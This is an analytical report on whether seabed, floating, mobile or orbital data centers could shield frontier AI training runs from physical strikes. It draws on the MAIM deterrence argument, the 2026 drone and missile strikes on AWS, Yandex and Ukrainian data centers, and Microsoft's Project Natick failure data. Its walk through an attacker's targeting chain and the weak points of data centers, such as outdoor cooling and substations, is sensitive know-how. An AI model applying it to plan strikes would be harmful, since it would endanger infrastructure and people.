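# Underwater, floating, mobile and orbital data centers as protection against strikes on AI training

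## What frontier AI training needs, and what an attacker needs

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of specialised chips that train and run AI models. The largest use as much electricity as a big city, and almost all of them are on land, in places that are easy to find on a map. Engineers have also put, or planned to put, computers in steel vessels on the seabed, on barges, in truck-sized containers and in satellites, usually for cheap cooling, fast construction or steady sunlight. Strikes hit ordinary data centers in the Gulf and in Russia in 2026, which raises the question of whether owners could also use these alternatives to make their computing harder to strike.

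*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival can build an AI powerful enough to dominate it, or one that the rival might lose control of. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state's actions could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical strikes, which they think will probably be unnecessary. This deterrence works only while every project remains easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think it will, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. They say that burying one would take three to five times as long as a normal build, raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and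 disloyal insiders. Even without being buried, a data center that an attacker could not find or hit would be safe from physical strikes, though it could still be hacked.

### Power, chips and heat

A frontier training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce one of the most capable AI models of its day. It runs on a cluster, a large number of AI chips joined by fast links to work on one job. The most convenient measure of a cluster's size is its power. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company filings. At the end of November 2026 it put the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 MW. Colossus 2 belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic trains and runs its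 models, was second at 1,037 MW. Only weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* had ranked it first. Both figures are for "IT power", the capacity of the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50%.

A training run may use only part of a site. Colossus 2 has at least three users, and a site of its size can carry many jobs at once. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the estimated power of individual runs, and the largest up to August 2026 drew a little over 100 MW. That may be an underestimate, since developers publish little about their newest models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* starts from Grok 4, a 2025 model from Musk's company that trained on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The computation used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so a run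 two years after Grok 4 would need some 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or fewer if runs get longer. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, that many would draw about 2 GW.

A cluster with 1 GW of IT power is therefore a reasonable benchmark. It is roughly ten times the largest run on Poleg's chart and half of what the trend implies for 2027. It will not stay at the frontier for long, because the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

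A gigawatt powers a little under half a million current Nvidia chips. In August 2026, Colossus 2 stood at 946 MW and held about 440,000 Nvidia chips of the B200 and B300 generation, according to company filings used in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. That is 2.15 kilowatts (kW) per chip, or 465,000 chips per gigawatt. A recent expansion at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, added 100,800 B300 chips for 206 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, which is about 490,000 chips per gigawatt. Amazon's Trainium2 is a smaller chip, and nearly 500,000 of them ran on 398 MW in the first buildings at New Carlisle, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, so a gigawatt would power about 1.25 million.

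The chips use less than half of a site's electricity. Epoch AI multiplies three overheads for a site at peak operation: 1.53 for the other parts of each server, 1.14 for network and management equipment, and 1.4 for cooling, lighting and power conversion losses. The site therefore needs 2.44 watts for every watt that reaches a chip, and practically all of that power ends up as heat.

That heat comes out of a very small space. Nvidia's standard cabinet, the NVL72, packs 72 chips into a rack a little over two metres tall with a footprint of about half a square metre. It uses over 100 kW, ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water, which carries it to large machines outdoors. The benchmark cluster would fill about 6,500 of these racks, which would cover less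 than half a soccer field if pushed together. The Abilene site covers more than 450 soccer fields. Most of a gigawatt data center is equipment for bringing electricity in and taking heat out, and any underwater or orbital version needs a substitute for that equipment.

### Links, repair and time

Nearly all large training runs are synchronous. In each of a run's many steps, every chip works briefly on its own share of the data or its own slice of the model and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The chips then exchange these results, and the next step begins only when the exchange is complete.

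Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, so one full exchange moves two terabytes. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second needs 160 seconds to move them, and a link a thousand times as fast needs 0.16 seconds. If the calculation between exchanges takes ten seconds, a cluster with the slow link spends about 94% of its time waiting. Real systems compress the exchange and overlap it with the calculation, which reduces the delay but does not remove it. Builders therefore pack chips tightly into racks and racks into halls, and spreading one run widely requires methods for training over slow links between sites. Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for about two years, partly because networks between sites add points of failure, though it called this far from clear.

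Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, is much easier to spread across distant sites than training. Each request occupies a small group of chips that does not have to wait for any other group. The distance to the customer also matters little, because a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Epoch AI notes that even a data center on the Moon would add only about two seconds. Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, is consistent with this. It extends over three states, which is unusual for a system of its size, and *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that most of its chips do inference. Good inference performance in a seabed or orbital data center is therefore weak evidence that it could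 host training.

Synchronous training is also vulnerable to breakdowns, because one failed chip or slow cable can hold up all the other chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says that running hundreds of thousands of chips together will take new techniques for dealing with hardware failures and with uneven delays between parts of the cluster. If each chip lasted five years on average (an assumption, and perhaps a generous one), a cluster of 465,000 would lose about 250 a day, or one every six minutes. Operators on land save the state of the model at intervals, restart from the last saved copy, and send a technician with a spare. The first two steps work anywhere, but whether a technician can reach the cluster depends on where it is.

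Training Grok 4 took about 500 trillion trillion operations. On 100,000 H100 equivalents, that is 29 days of non-stop work at the chips' theoretical top speed. Real runs never reach that speed, so the training presumably took longer. The 1 GW benchmark could do the same work in two and a half days. A model that needed 25 times as much, as two years of fivefold annual growth implies, would occupy it for at least two months. An attacker who wants to interrupt a frontier run therefore has weeks or months to do so, plus the time it takes to build the site.

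### The targeting chain

To stop a training run with a physical strike, an attacker has to find the site, identify it as the one that matters, keep track of it until a weapon is ready, reach it, damage it badly enough, and confirm the damage. American military doctrine has a similar sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A failure at any step prevents the strike or wastes it.

An attacker can find a large data center on land without a spy satellite. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse in commercial satellite photos: cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and a substation. When Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in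 Indiana. They have catalogued 99 sites this way, which they estimate hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 79%). The sites they miss tend to be below 100 MW, and some of Amazon's buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside. A gigawatt site seems much less likely to escape notice, particularly if an intelligence agency is looking for it.

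Identification is harder, and public evidence is of limited help. In early November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity at Huawei's data center in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents within a week because its researchers had changed their view of which chips were inside. Their estimate of the site's power hardly moved. Overhead images cannot show whether those chips are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions, and often cannot show whose model it is. An attacker needs spies or hackers to find that out, and espionage is the first rung on the MAIM ladder.

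Tracking a building takes no effort because it doesn't move, and its construction gives an attacker long notice. At New Carlisle, bulldozers began clearing land in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were running by June 2025. Reaching the site depends on the attacker's range and the owner's defences. The most vulnerable equipment is outdoors, since cooling equipment has to be in the open air to shed its heat, and breaking it or the substation would stop the training run without damaging any chips. Such a strike would probably delay the owner more than it would hurt them financially. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which about $26 billion goes on servers and networks, and these could survive. The attacker could easily confirm the result, because anyone with a thermal camera on a drone can see whether a data center is giving off heat.

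### Five protections

When an attacker targets a fixed site on land, identification is the only hard step before launch. An owner can try to make the other steps harder in five ways, but each takes away something that training needs.

| Protection | Steps it obstructs | What it costs a training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Remoteness: being far away | Reaching, and sometimes confirming | Repair crews and spare parts have to cover the distance too |
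| Mobility: moving | Tracking, and therefore reaching | Power and data links have to move with the chips |
| Concealment: being hidden | Finding, identifying, confirming | Power supply and waste heat become things to disguise |
| Dispersal: being spread out | Damaging, since one hit destroys only a share | Exchanges between chips slow down |
| Hardening: being physically tough | Damaging | Money, construction time and room to expand |

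Remoteness makes a data center harder to reach, but not necessarily harder to find. A satellite is remote, but it follows a predictable path that other states can observe. A container in a city warehouse would be easy to reach but might go undetected. Mobility protects a data center only if it moves more often than the attacker looks for it, so a barge that stays at one pier for two years gains no protection from being mobile.

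The drawbacks also grow with scale. One rack in a truck is easy to hide and move, but 6,500 racks need a power station and a way to get rid of more than a gigawatt of heat. All five protections are aimed at physical strikes. A hacker could corrupt a training run over the network, or an insider could do it from a desk, without knowing where the chips are.

### Six questions for every case

Whether a seabed vessel, a ship, a truck or a satellite could replace a data center in Tennessee depends on six questions, three about training and three about attack.

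1. How much power does it supply? Against the 1 GW benchmark, 100 MW would be enough for a run about the size of the largest on Poleg's chart. A few megawatts would be enough for inference.
2. How well do its links join the chips? The weakest link counts, so a fast network inside each vessel or satellite does not help much if the connection between them is slow.
3. How easily can anyone repair it? If nobody can, the owner has to install spares at the start and accept that the cluster will shrink.
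4. How easily can an attacker find it, identify it and keep track of it? Heat, cables, launches and port visits all count as clues.
5. How easily can a weapon reach it, or reach something it depends on, such as a power cable or a ground station?
6. How much loss can it absorb? A gigawatt made up of 1 MW units has a thousand of them, and losing one costs a thousandth of the capacity plus a restart from the last saved copy. If all thousand units share one cable to the shore, the attacker needs only the cable.

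## The 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf and in Russia

Armies have long attacked government computing sites, but deliberate strikes on commercial data centers are new. Iran's attacks on Amazon's cloud data centers in March 2026 were among the first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. By October, Russia and Ukraine were also striking each other's data centers. All of these sites were on land at fixed locations. An underwater, mobile or orbital cluster is worth considering as protection only if it would have survived such attacks better.

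### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers. The zones in a region are far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. Because they also have to work together, they are all within 100 km of each other (Fortune, 2026).

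At about 4:30 in the afternoon on March 1, Dubai time, objects hit a data center in one of AWS's three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. Firefighters cut off the building's power, including its generators, according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media. AWS at first told customers about a "localized power issue" and said recovery was hours away, according to IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). A second UAE zone also failed, and a zone in Bahrain lost power the next morning. About a day and a half after the first hit, AWS said drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and another had struck close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it, according to a notice that appears in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

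TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans rely on zones to back each other up, so they failed when two of the three UAE zones were lost at once. The third zone kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two.

Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again around March 23, though AWS did not confirm direct damage, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). On March 31 Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies in the Middle East, and on April 1 Iran attacked again. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility but did not name the company. The *Financial Times*, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified it as AWS, and Amazon did not comment, according to MEA Tech Watch's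 *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (2026). News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reported that the Guards said they were targeting data centers that support "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations. AWS has not said what the buildings were running.

On the day of that attack, the database company MongoDB, which runs its service on AWS, told customers that nothing it hosted in Bahrain was working (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026, its running log of the outage). Most AWS customers had already left the region, according to Arab48's news report *أمازون ويب سيرفيسز" تفشل في استعادة منشآتها السحابية المتضررة في البحرين* (2026). AWS had urged them to leave in March, before the loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline.

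### Strikes on Ukrainian and Russian data centers

Russia damaged a major Kyiv data center in July 2026 and began a sustained campaign against others in late September. Its attack on September 23 disrupted the internet for around 100,000 households, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*. The hosting company MiroHost lost the data center that housed its Ukrainian equipment, but 90 to 95% of its customers used servers outside Ukraine and noticed nothing. Another operator, Cosmonova, reported damage on September 25 and again on September 26, when its site stopped operating, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*.

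Russia's defense ministry claimed several of these strikes and said the sites handled traffic for Ukraine's military or security agencies. Ukraine's foreign minister called the sites civilian infrastructure, and *Kyiv Independent* could not verify the Russian claims. The ministry made a similar claim about the De Novo data center in Kyiv on September 30, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated it in *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026). On October 19 a ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at a data center owned by the telecoms company Datagroup. The company said it could not restore the site, according to NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

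Ukraine started hitting Russian data centers on October 8. President Volodymyr Zelensky did not claim the strikes outright but said Ukraine was responding "in mirror-like fashion" to attacks on its own data centers, according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. The first three targets belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's dominant search engine and develops AI models.

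Cloud customers of the Yandex data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, began losing service at about 1:31 a.m. on October 8, and a fire shut the site down. The data center shares its grounds with a machine-tool plant that supplies the arms industry. The Kyiv Independent could not establish whether the drones were aimed at the data center or the plant (*Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*).

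The next day drones hit Yandex's Kaluga data center, a 63 MW site of 1.4 million square feet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Yandex confirmed that the attack had completely disabled several modules, and the Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point said its FP-1 drones had done the damage, according to IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia*.

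On October 11 a third attack shut down Yandex's entire site at Vladimir. The company told cloud customers that its remaining capacity was unstable and that they should use any other recovery plan they had, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026).

Ukraine then struck a data center and AI hub of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, at Balakovo on October 14, and a data center serving the social network VKontakte in the St Petersburg area on October 18. The companies have said little about the damage, according to *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. VK, which owns VKontakte, said its services kept running normally. A history of the attacks in *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026), published in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti on December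 2, lists no strike on a Russian data center after October 18.

### How a drone stops a data center

Fortune reported that a relatively light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data center, because the building is huge and packed with servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Much of the harm comes after the blast. AWS listed structural damage, lost power and, at some sites, water damage from firefighting.

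Power is an especially weak point. Generators protect a site when the grid fails, but at the first UAE site the fire department switched them off too. In Bahrain, a near miss caused the damage in early March, and the affected zone was still impaired more than three weeks later. AWS said recovery there required repairs to the building, the cooling and the power systems, as well as safety checks and coordination with local authorities.

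Smoke may have done much of the damage at Yandex, whose data centers cool their servers with outside air. This method is efficient, and all of Yandex's cooling, lighting and other overheads add only about 10% to the power its computing equipment uses, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» модернизировал дата-центры для быстрого внедрения ИИ* (2026). But it also gives smoke from a nearby fire a direct route to the electronics. T-invariant, a Russian-language science outlet, found that soot got into the racks and caused widespread short circuits, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026). It also reported that the attacks stopped all three of Yandex's supercomputers indefinitely.

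Yandex says the supercomputers were unharmed and that it is moving them to new sites, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). Yandex gave no date for switching them back on. No independent source has confirmed either Yandex's account or UA.News's. Yandex has customers and shareholders to reassure, and UA.News is a Ukrainian outlet reporting a Ukrainian success. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a company could describe sooty servers as undamaged and still need months to clean them. Either way, the machines were out of service when Yandex announced the move.

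They were small by frontier standards. Their combined peak speed was about 70 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second), going by the figures in TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. They used Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that reaches 19.5 trillion operations a second on this measure, so all three together had fewer than 4,000 chips. The 1 GW benchmark has about 465,000 much faster ones. According to CNews, Yandex also trains models at night on servers that answer customers' requests by day, so damage to its ordinary cloud halls may have reduced its training capacity too.

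A frontier cluster would probably be less exposed to soot because its chips are liquid-cooled, so its halls need less outside air. A fire inside the building would still fill the halls with smoke, and the cluster would still depend on pumps and outdoor cooling equipment.

### How long the outages lasted

AWS's estimates of recovery time at its Gulf sites grew from hours to months, and it eventually gave up on some of them. Most recovery forecasts for Russia come from outsiders.

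| Site | Estimate or outcome | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, first UAE zone hit | Hours (March 1); beyond recovery (September 15) | AWS |
| AWS, other two UAE zones | Still under repair (September 15) | AWS |
| AWS, Bahrain | "At least a day" (March 2); several months (April 30); beyond recovery (September 15) | AWS |
| Yandex's main services | Back by the end of October, about three weeks after the strikes | Vedomosti |
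| Yandex's supercomputers | No restart date | Yandex |
| Yandex's supercomputers | Up to half a year to clean the servers, years to replace ruined chips | T-invariant, via UA.News |
| All five Russian sites | "Months, if not years" | Most of the experts behind the Associated Press report |
| Datagroup, Ukraine | Beyond recovery | Datagroup |

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported the announcement that the data and computing resources customers had left in the Gulf could not be recovered. AWS is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and will say more about Bahrain's future in early 2027. Its September notice, reproduced by StatusGator, also lists the third UAE zone among those still affected. That zone was working normally in early March, and the notice includes no explanation for the change.

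Yandex recovered much faster than that, partly because it didn't wait for repairs. It opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which it says usually takes months, and recovered all but 2.84% of its customers' data. The rest was lost because of "critical damage to equipment" and missing backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. So the drones must have ruined at least some hardware, whatever happened to the supercomputers. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing.

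The owner of a training run could take the same precaution by keeping its saved copies at another site, but continuing the run is harder. A cloud company can spread its customers over its remaining capacity, but a synchronous run needs another large cluster, and owners without one would have to wait for repairs. AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE six and a half months after the first strike, longer than a typical frontier run.

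Russia also has trouble getting chips. According to Free Press Journal, Sberbank says Russian AI developers are six to nine months behind American and Chinese ones and the main bottleneck is chip imports, which sanctions restrict. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, says the strikes put Russia "far behind in the AI race". His claim seems too strong if Yandex's supercomputers did survive. It is more plausible if T-invariant is right about the chips, but the machines were already old and Russia was already behind.

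### What a better-protected cluster has to beat

Attackers had little trouble finding these sites. The governor of Ryazan region had publicly described the Sasovo data center in 2022, and Iran hit Amazon's data centers even though the company does not usually disclose how many it operates. Cloud companies' outage notices also help attackers confirm the damage. AWS posted its first notice about 20 minutes after the first hit, and Yandex Cloud reported the power failure at Sasovo during the night of the strike. A cluster used only for training has no outside customers to notify, so its owner could keep quiet about an outage.

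Cheap drones with small warheads shut down entire sites, and in Bahrain one did serious damage without a direct hit. Protection against drones may not be enough, though, since Russia used a ballistic missile against Datagroup.

The Kremlin had told data center operators to prepare for drone attacks. It isn't clear why the defenses near Yandex's sites failed, but Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia has too few air defenses for such a large country. Distance didn't protect St Petersburg, which is more than 800 km from Ukraine. American interceptors are also in short supply because the war with Iran has used up much of the stock of Patriot missiles.

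Yandex had practiced for losing one of its six data centers, but it lost full or partial use of three within four days. AWS had also designed its regions to survive the failure of a single zone. VK's services stayed up after a single strike on one site. Accidents rarely disable several sites in the same week, but an attacker can do so deliberately. Splitting a cluster into many units therefore helps only if an attacker cannot hit most of them in quick succession.

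**Slow replacement.** An owner without spare chips, or without a second site with enough power, could be out of action for months.

It is uncertain how well this applies to a frontier cluster. Kaluga's 63 MW is about a sixteenth of the 1 GW benchmark, and nobody has attacked a gigawatt site. Iran threatened OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abu Dhabi, which was planned as a gigawatt cluster. One small warhead would probably destroy a smaller share of a gigawatt site than of Kaluga, and the owner could restart the training run on the remaining chips. But if the warhead hit a substation or cooling plant that served the entire site, the larger site could shut down just as completely.

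The defenders were also weaker than the United States or China would be at home. Russia had been at war for more than four years and was short of air defenses, and the Gulf states were within easy reach of Iranian drones. A data center in Tennessee is thousands of kilometers from any hostile launch site, so an attacker would need long-range missiles or a way to launch drones from nearby. None of the attackers said they were trying to stop a training run. These strikes were part of ordinary wars, so they are weak evidence about MAIM's assumption that a state would attack a rival's AI project in peacetime.

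Owners and governments have started to adapt. Yandex has not disclosed where its new cloud zone is. President Vladimir Putin signed a decree on November 2 that makes commercial data centers hold 10% of their capacity in reserve for services that have to survive attacks and internet shutdowns. Some Russian companies are looking at hosting in Kazakhstan, according to TechRadar, and Ukraine is moving digital infrastructure underground. The UAE is reviewing some of its plans for huge AI data centers and, according to Arab48, considering several smaller sites, underground halls and blast-resistant buildings. These measures cover dispersal, concealment, hardening and, for companies that host abroad, distance, but none involves a data center that can move.

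## Microsoft's Project Natick

Years before the 2026 strikes, Microsoft tested servers on the seabed, out of reach of aerial drones, in a research project called Natick that grew out of a paper two employees wrote in 2013. It ran one sealed vessel off California for three months in 2015 and a much larger one off Scotland from 2018 to 2020. Microsoft was not trying to protect the servers from attack, but the project provides some evidence on whether a cluster could run where technicians cannot go. Nobody touched the machines in the Scottish vessel for two years, and very few of them broke, though they were ordinary servers.

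### What Microsoft wanted from the sea

Microsoft employees Sean James, who had served on a US Navy submarine, and Todd Rawlings argued that seawater could cool a data center cheaply. By the time Microsoft launched the project in mid-2014, it had other attractions besides cooling. More than half of the world's people live within about 120 miles of a coast, so a seabed data center could be close to its customers without taking up expensive city land. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, the project's manager, Ben Cutler, gave the example of a web page that needs a couple of hundred exchanges with a server. Those exchanges add up to about two seconds if the server is 1,000 km away, but the page appears almost at once if the server is nearby.

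Microsoft also hoped to run the vessels on offshore wind or tidal power, and to have a standard factory-built unit working within 90 days of deciding to order it. The Scottish vessel took much longer: according to the timeline in Microsoft's *Project Natick*, the company chose a contractor in November 2016 and the vessel started work 19 months later, in June 2018. So 90 days is what a repeat order of a finished design might take.

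Being near customers is worth nothing to a training run. Cheap cooling and fast construction would be worth a lot.

Security came up in the podcast only as a matter of keeping people away from the equipment. Cutler said that a commercial vessel would sit deeper than the test vessel, partly to make it harder for people to reach, and that Microsoft also wanted to detect anything moving nearby. He contrasted this with a submarine, saying "We're not trying to hide," since the vessels would always be in some country's coastal waters and under its laws. Microsoft published the location of the Scottish test site and showed live video from a camera on the vessel.

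### The two vessels

The first vessel, the *Leona Philpot*, was mainly a test of cooling. It held a single rack, with 24 servers in a third of the space and electric heaters in the rest to produce the heat of a full load. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Undersea Data Center*, the vessel weighed 38,000 pounds and spent 105 days in about 30 feet of water, with no leaks or hardware failures.

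The second, the *Northern Isles*, was a full-scale prototype, a steel pressure vessel 12.2 meters long and 2.8 meters in diameter. It was about the size of a 40-foot shipping container so that ordinary trucks and ships could carry it. Naval Group, a French submarine builder, led its design and construction. It held 12 racks with 864 servers and 27.6 petabytes of disk storage. Microsoft's *Facts and figures* lists its power consumption as 240 kW, and Microsoft's 2018 announcement gives a similar figure for full capacity.

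Engineers filled the vessel with dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure and bolted it shut. Pipes carried seawater through a radiator on the back of each rack and out again, an arrangement that Naval Group adapted from submarines. The water came out about 0.8°C warmer than it went in. Data center operators measure efficiency by dividing a site's total power by the power its computers use. Cutler gave a ratio of 1.07 for the vessel and about 1.125 for Microsoft's modern data centers on land. The servers ran about 10°C cooler than those on land.

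On June 1, 2018, a crew lowered the *Northern Isles* 117 feet (36 meters) to a rock slab off the Orkney Islands, at a test site for tidal and wave power. The job took ten winches, a crane, a special barge and a remotely operated underwater vehicle. Storm waves there can exceed 60 feet, so the crew had to wait for unusually calm seas. Lowering the vessel took a full day, as did raising it on July 9, 2020.

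One cable carried both electricity from the Orkney grid and the fiber-optic data link. Cutler said the data center would keep operating if a hurricane broke the link, but that would only be true of a vessel with its own power supply at sea. The vessel's connection to Microsoft's corporate network was due to end in May 2020, before the recovery, and new equipment would have taken two to three months to arrive, so network engineers built a replacement in software. In Microsoft's account of that work (2020), engineer Mike Shepperd said that losing the connection and shutting the vessel down could have compromised the research.

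A training cluster would depend less on its data link than a cloud service does. If it had its own power and stored its training data and saved copies of the model on board, it could keep training for some time after losing contact with the shore.

### Six failures out of 855

Microsoft compared the 855 sealed servers with a control group of 135 in a normal data center on land. Nobody did maintenance in the vessel for 25 months and eight days. In that time, six servers at sea and eight on land broke, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*.

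The server failure rate was 0.70% at sea and 5.93% on land, or 8.4 times as high, which matches Microsoft's claim that its underwater servers failed one-eighth as often.

That ratio rests on only 14 failures. The standard error of its logarithm is the square root of 1/6 − 1/855 + 1/8 − 1/135, or 0.53. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction on the log scale gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to about 24, so the true ratio could easily be 4 or 15. The underwater servers' advantage is still very unlikely to be due to chance. If both groups had been equally reliable, the probability of eight or more of the 14 failures occurring among the 135 servers on land would have been less than one in 5,000.

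Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if each server were an independent test. All the underwater servers shared one vessel, and the control group filled only a couple of racks in one building. A second vessel might have leaked, or a different building might have had fewer failures. The vessel held 864 servers, but the comparison covers only 855, and Data Center Dynamics does not explain why. If the other nine had all failed, the ratio would drop to 3.4.

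The cause of the difference is still uncertain. When Microsoft announced the results in 2020, its main hypothesis was that nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and that no one was there to bump the components. In 2018 Cutler had put more weight on temperature, saying that running equipment 10°C cooler could double its life expectancy. The vessel differed from the control group in all these ways at once, so the trial could not separate their effects. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Microsoft was still studying the possible reasons.

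If Natick's servers failed less often mainly because of the nitrogen and the absence of people, an operator could get much of the benefit from a sealed, unstaffed hall on land, a possibility Microsoft itself raised.

For an AI cluster, the trial's gaps matter as much as its result. The vessel was supposed to run for up to five years without maintenance, but Microsoft raised it after two, so the trial could not show whether failures become more common as sealed hardware ages. It had programmable chips for speeding up certain tasks, but none of the high-power chips that train frontier models. More than 18 groups inside Microsoft used it, and in 2020 it worked on COVID-19 research for Folding at Home and World Community Grid. Those two projects divide their work into independent jobs for volunteers' computers, which is close to the opposite of synchronous training. When a Natick server failed,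 Microsoft took it offline and the others kept running.

### From one vessel to a gigawatt

A gigawatt of computing equipment would take about 4,200 vessels like the *Northern Isles*, at 240 kW each, or closer to 4,500 if the 240 kW includes the vessel's own overhead. In early conversations about scaling up the project, Microsoft discussed linking "a dozen or more" vessels. A dozen would total about 3 MW.

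Modern AI racks would greatly change this count. The *Northern Isles* used 20 kW per rack, while a 72-chip NVL72 rack would draw about 155 kW at Colossus 2's power per chip. A vessel with twelve NVL72 racks would hold 864 chips and draw nearly 2 MW, about eight times as much as the original. About 540 such vessels would make up the benchmark cluster.

| | *Northern Isles* as built | Same vessel with 12 NVL72 racks |
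|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | 20 kW | About 155 kW |
| Computing power per vessel | Up to 240 kW | About 1.9 MW |
| Vessels for 1 GW | About 4,200 | About 540 |
| Time for one barge to lower them all, at one a day | 11 years | 1.5 years |
| Seabed under the support frames, placed edge to edge | 0.76 square km | 0.1 square km |

The right-hand column applies only if the racks, with their pumps and power equipment, fit into the tube. They are about as tall as ordinary racks, so they may fit, but no one tried it in Natick. The installation times are also optimistic because they require calm seas every day. But several barges could share the work, and Cutler expected any larger pilot to lower the vessels more efficiently.

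The sea helps most with cooling. If Natick's 1.07 ratio of total power to computing power held at this scale, a gigawatt of computing would need only about 70 MW of overhead, compared with 200 to 500 MW on land. Warming seawater by only 0.8°C, as Natick did, would still take about 330 cubic meters a second, roughly five times the average flow of the Thames in London. A larger temperature rise would reduce the flow proportionally, but the discharged water would be warmer. Cutler thought that local warming was manageable as long as the vessels were not packed too densely, so a real site would have to be much larger than the table suggests.

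The radiators would have to change too. In Natick, air carried the heat from the chips to the radiator at the back of each rack. AI racks are liquid-cooled, so a vessel would need an internal liquid loop that passes the heat to the seawater. That adds pumps, joints and hoses that nobody could repair, and any leak would be inside the sealed vessel with the electronics.

If AI chips last five years on average, which is still an assumption, and none are repaired, the benchmark cluster would lose about 3% of its chips during a two-month training run, 18% in a year and 63% in five years. If sealing cut the failure rate of AI chips as much as it did for Natick's servers, the loss would be 0.4% in two months and 11% in five years. It is unknown whether it would, since the causes of failure may be quite different in a chip that runs at full load and many times the power.

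So a new sealed cluster could probably finish one training run if its owner installed a few percent more chips than the run needed. But the failures would be spread across many racks. At the higher failure rate, about nine racks in ten would lose at least one of their 72 chips within two months, and at the lower rate about a quarter would. The chips in an NVL72 are meant to work together, so the software would have to route work around the dead ones, or the owner would lose the use of some healthy chips too. A broken pump or network switch could be much worse. Losing an entire vessel would remove about 0.2% of the cluster's chips, and raising it for repair would require another calm day and a barge.

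The trial did not test links between vessels, because it used only one. Light covers a kilometer of fiber in about five microseconds, and 540 vessels could fit within a few kilometers of each other, so distance would not be the obstacle. Capacity is a harder problem. Synchronous training of a trillion-parameter model needs something like 100 terabits a second. A land cluster gets that capacity from thousands of short cables, which technicians plug in by hand and replace when they fail. At Orkney, an underwater vehicle fetched one cable from the seabed, and the crew attached it to the vessel at the surface before lowering both. A seabed cluster would need far more fibers through the wall of every vessel, with watertight connections that last for years. Engineers might well be able to develop these, but they would add more parts that could fail where technicians can't reach them.

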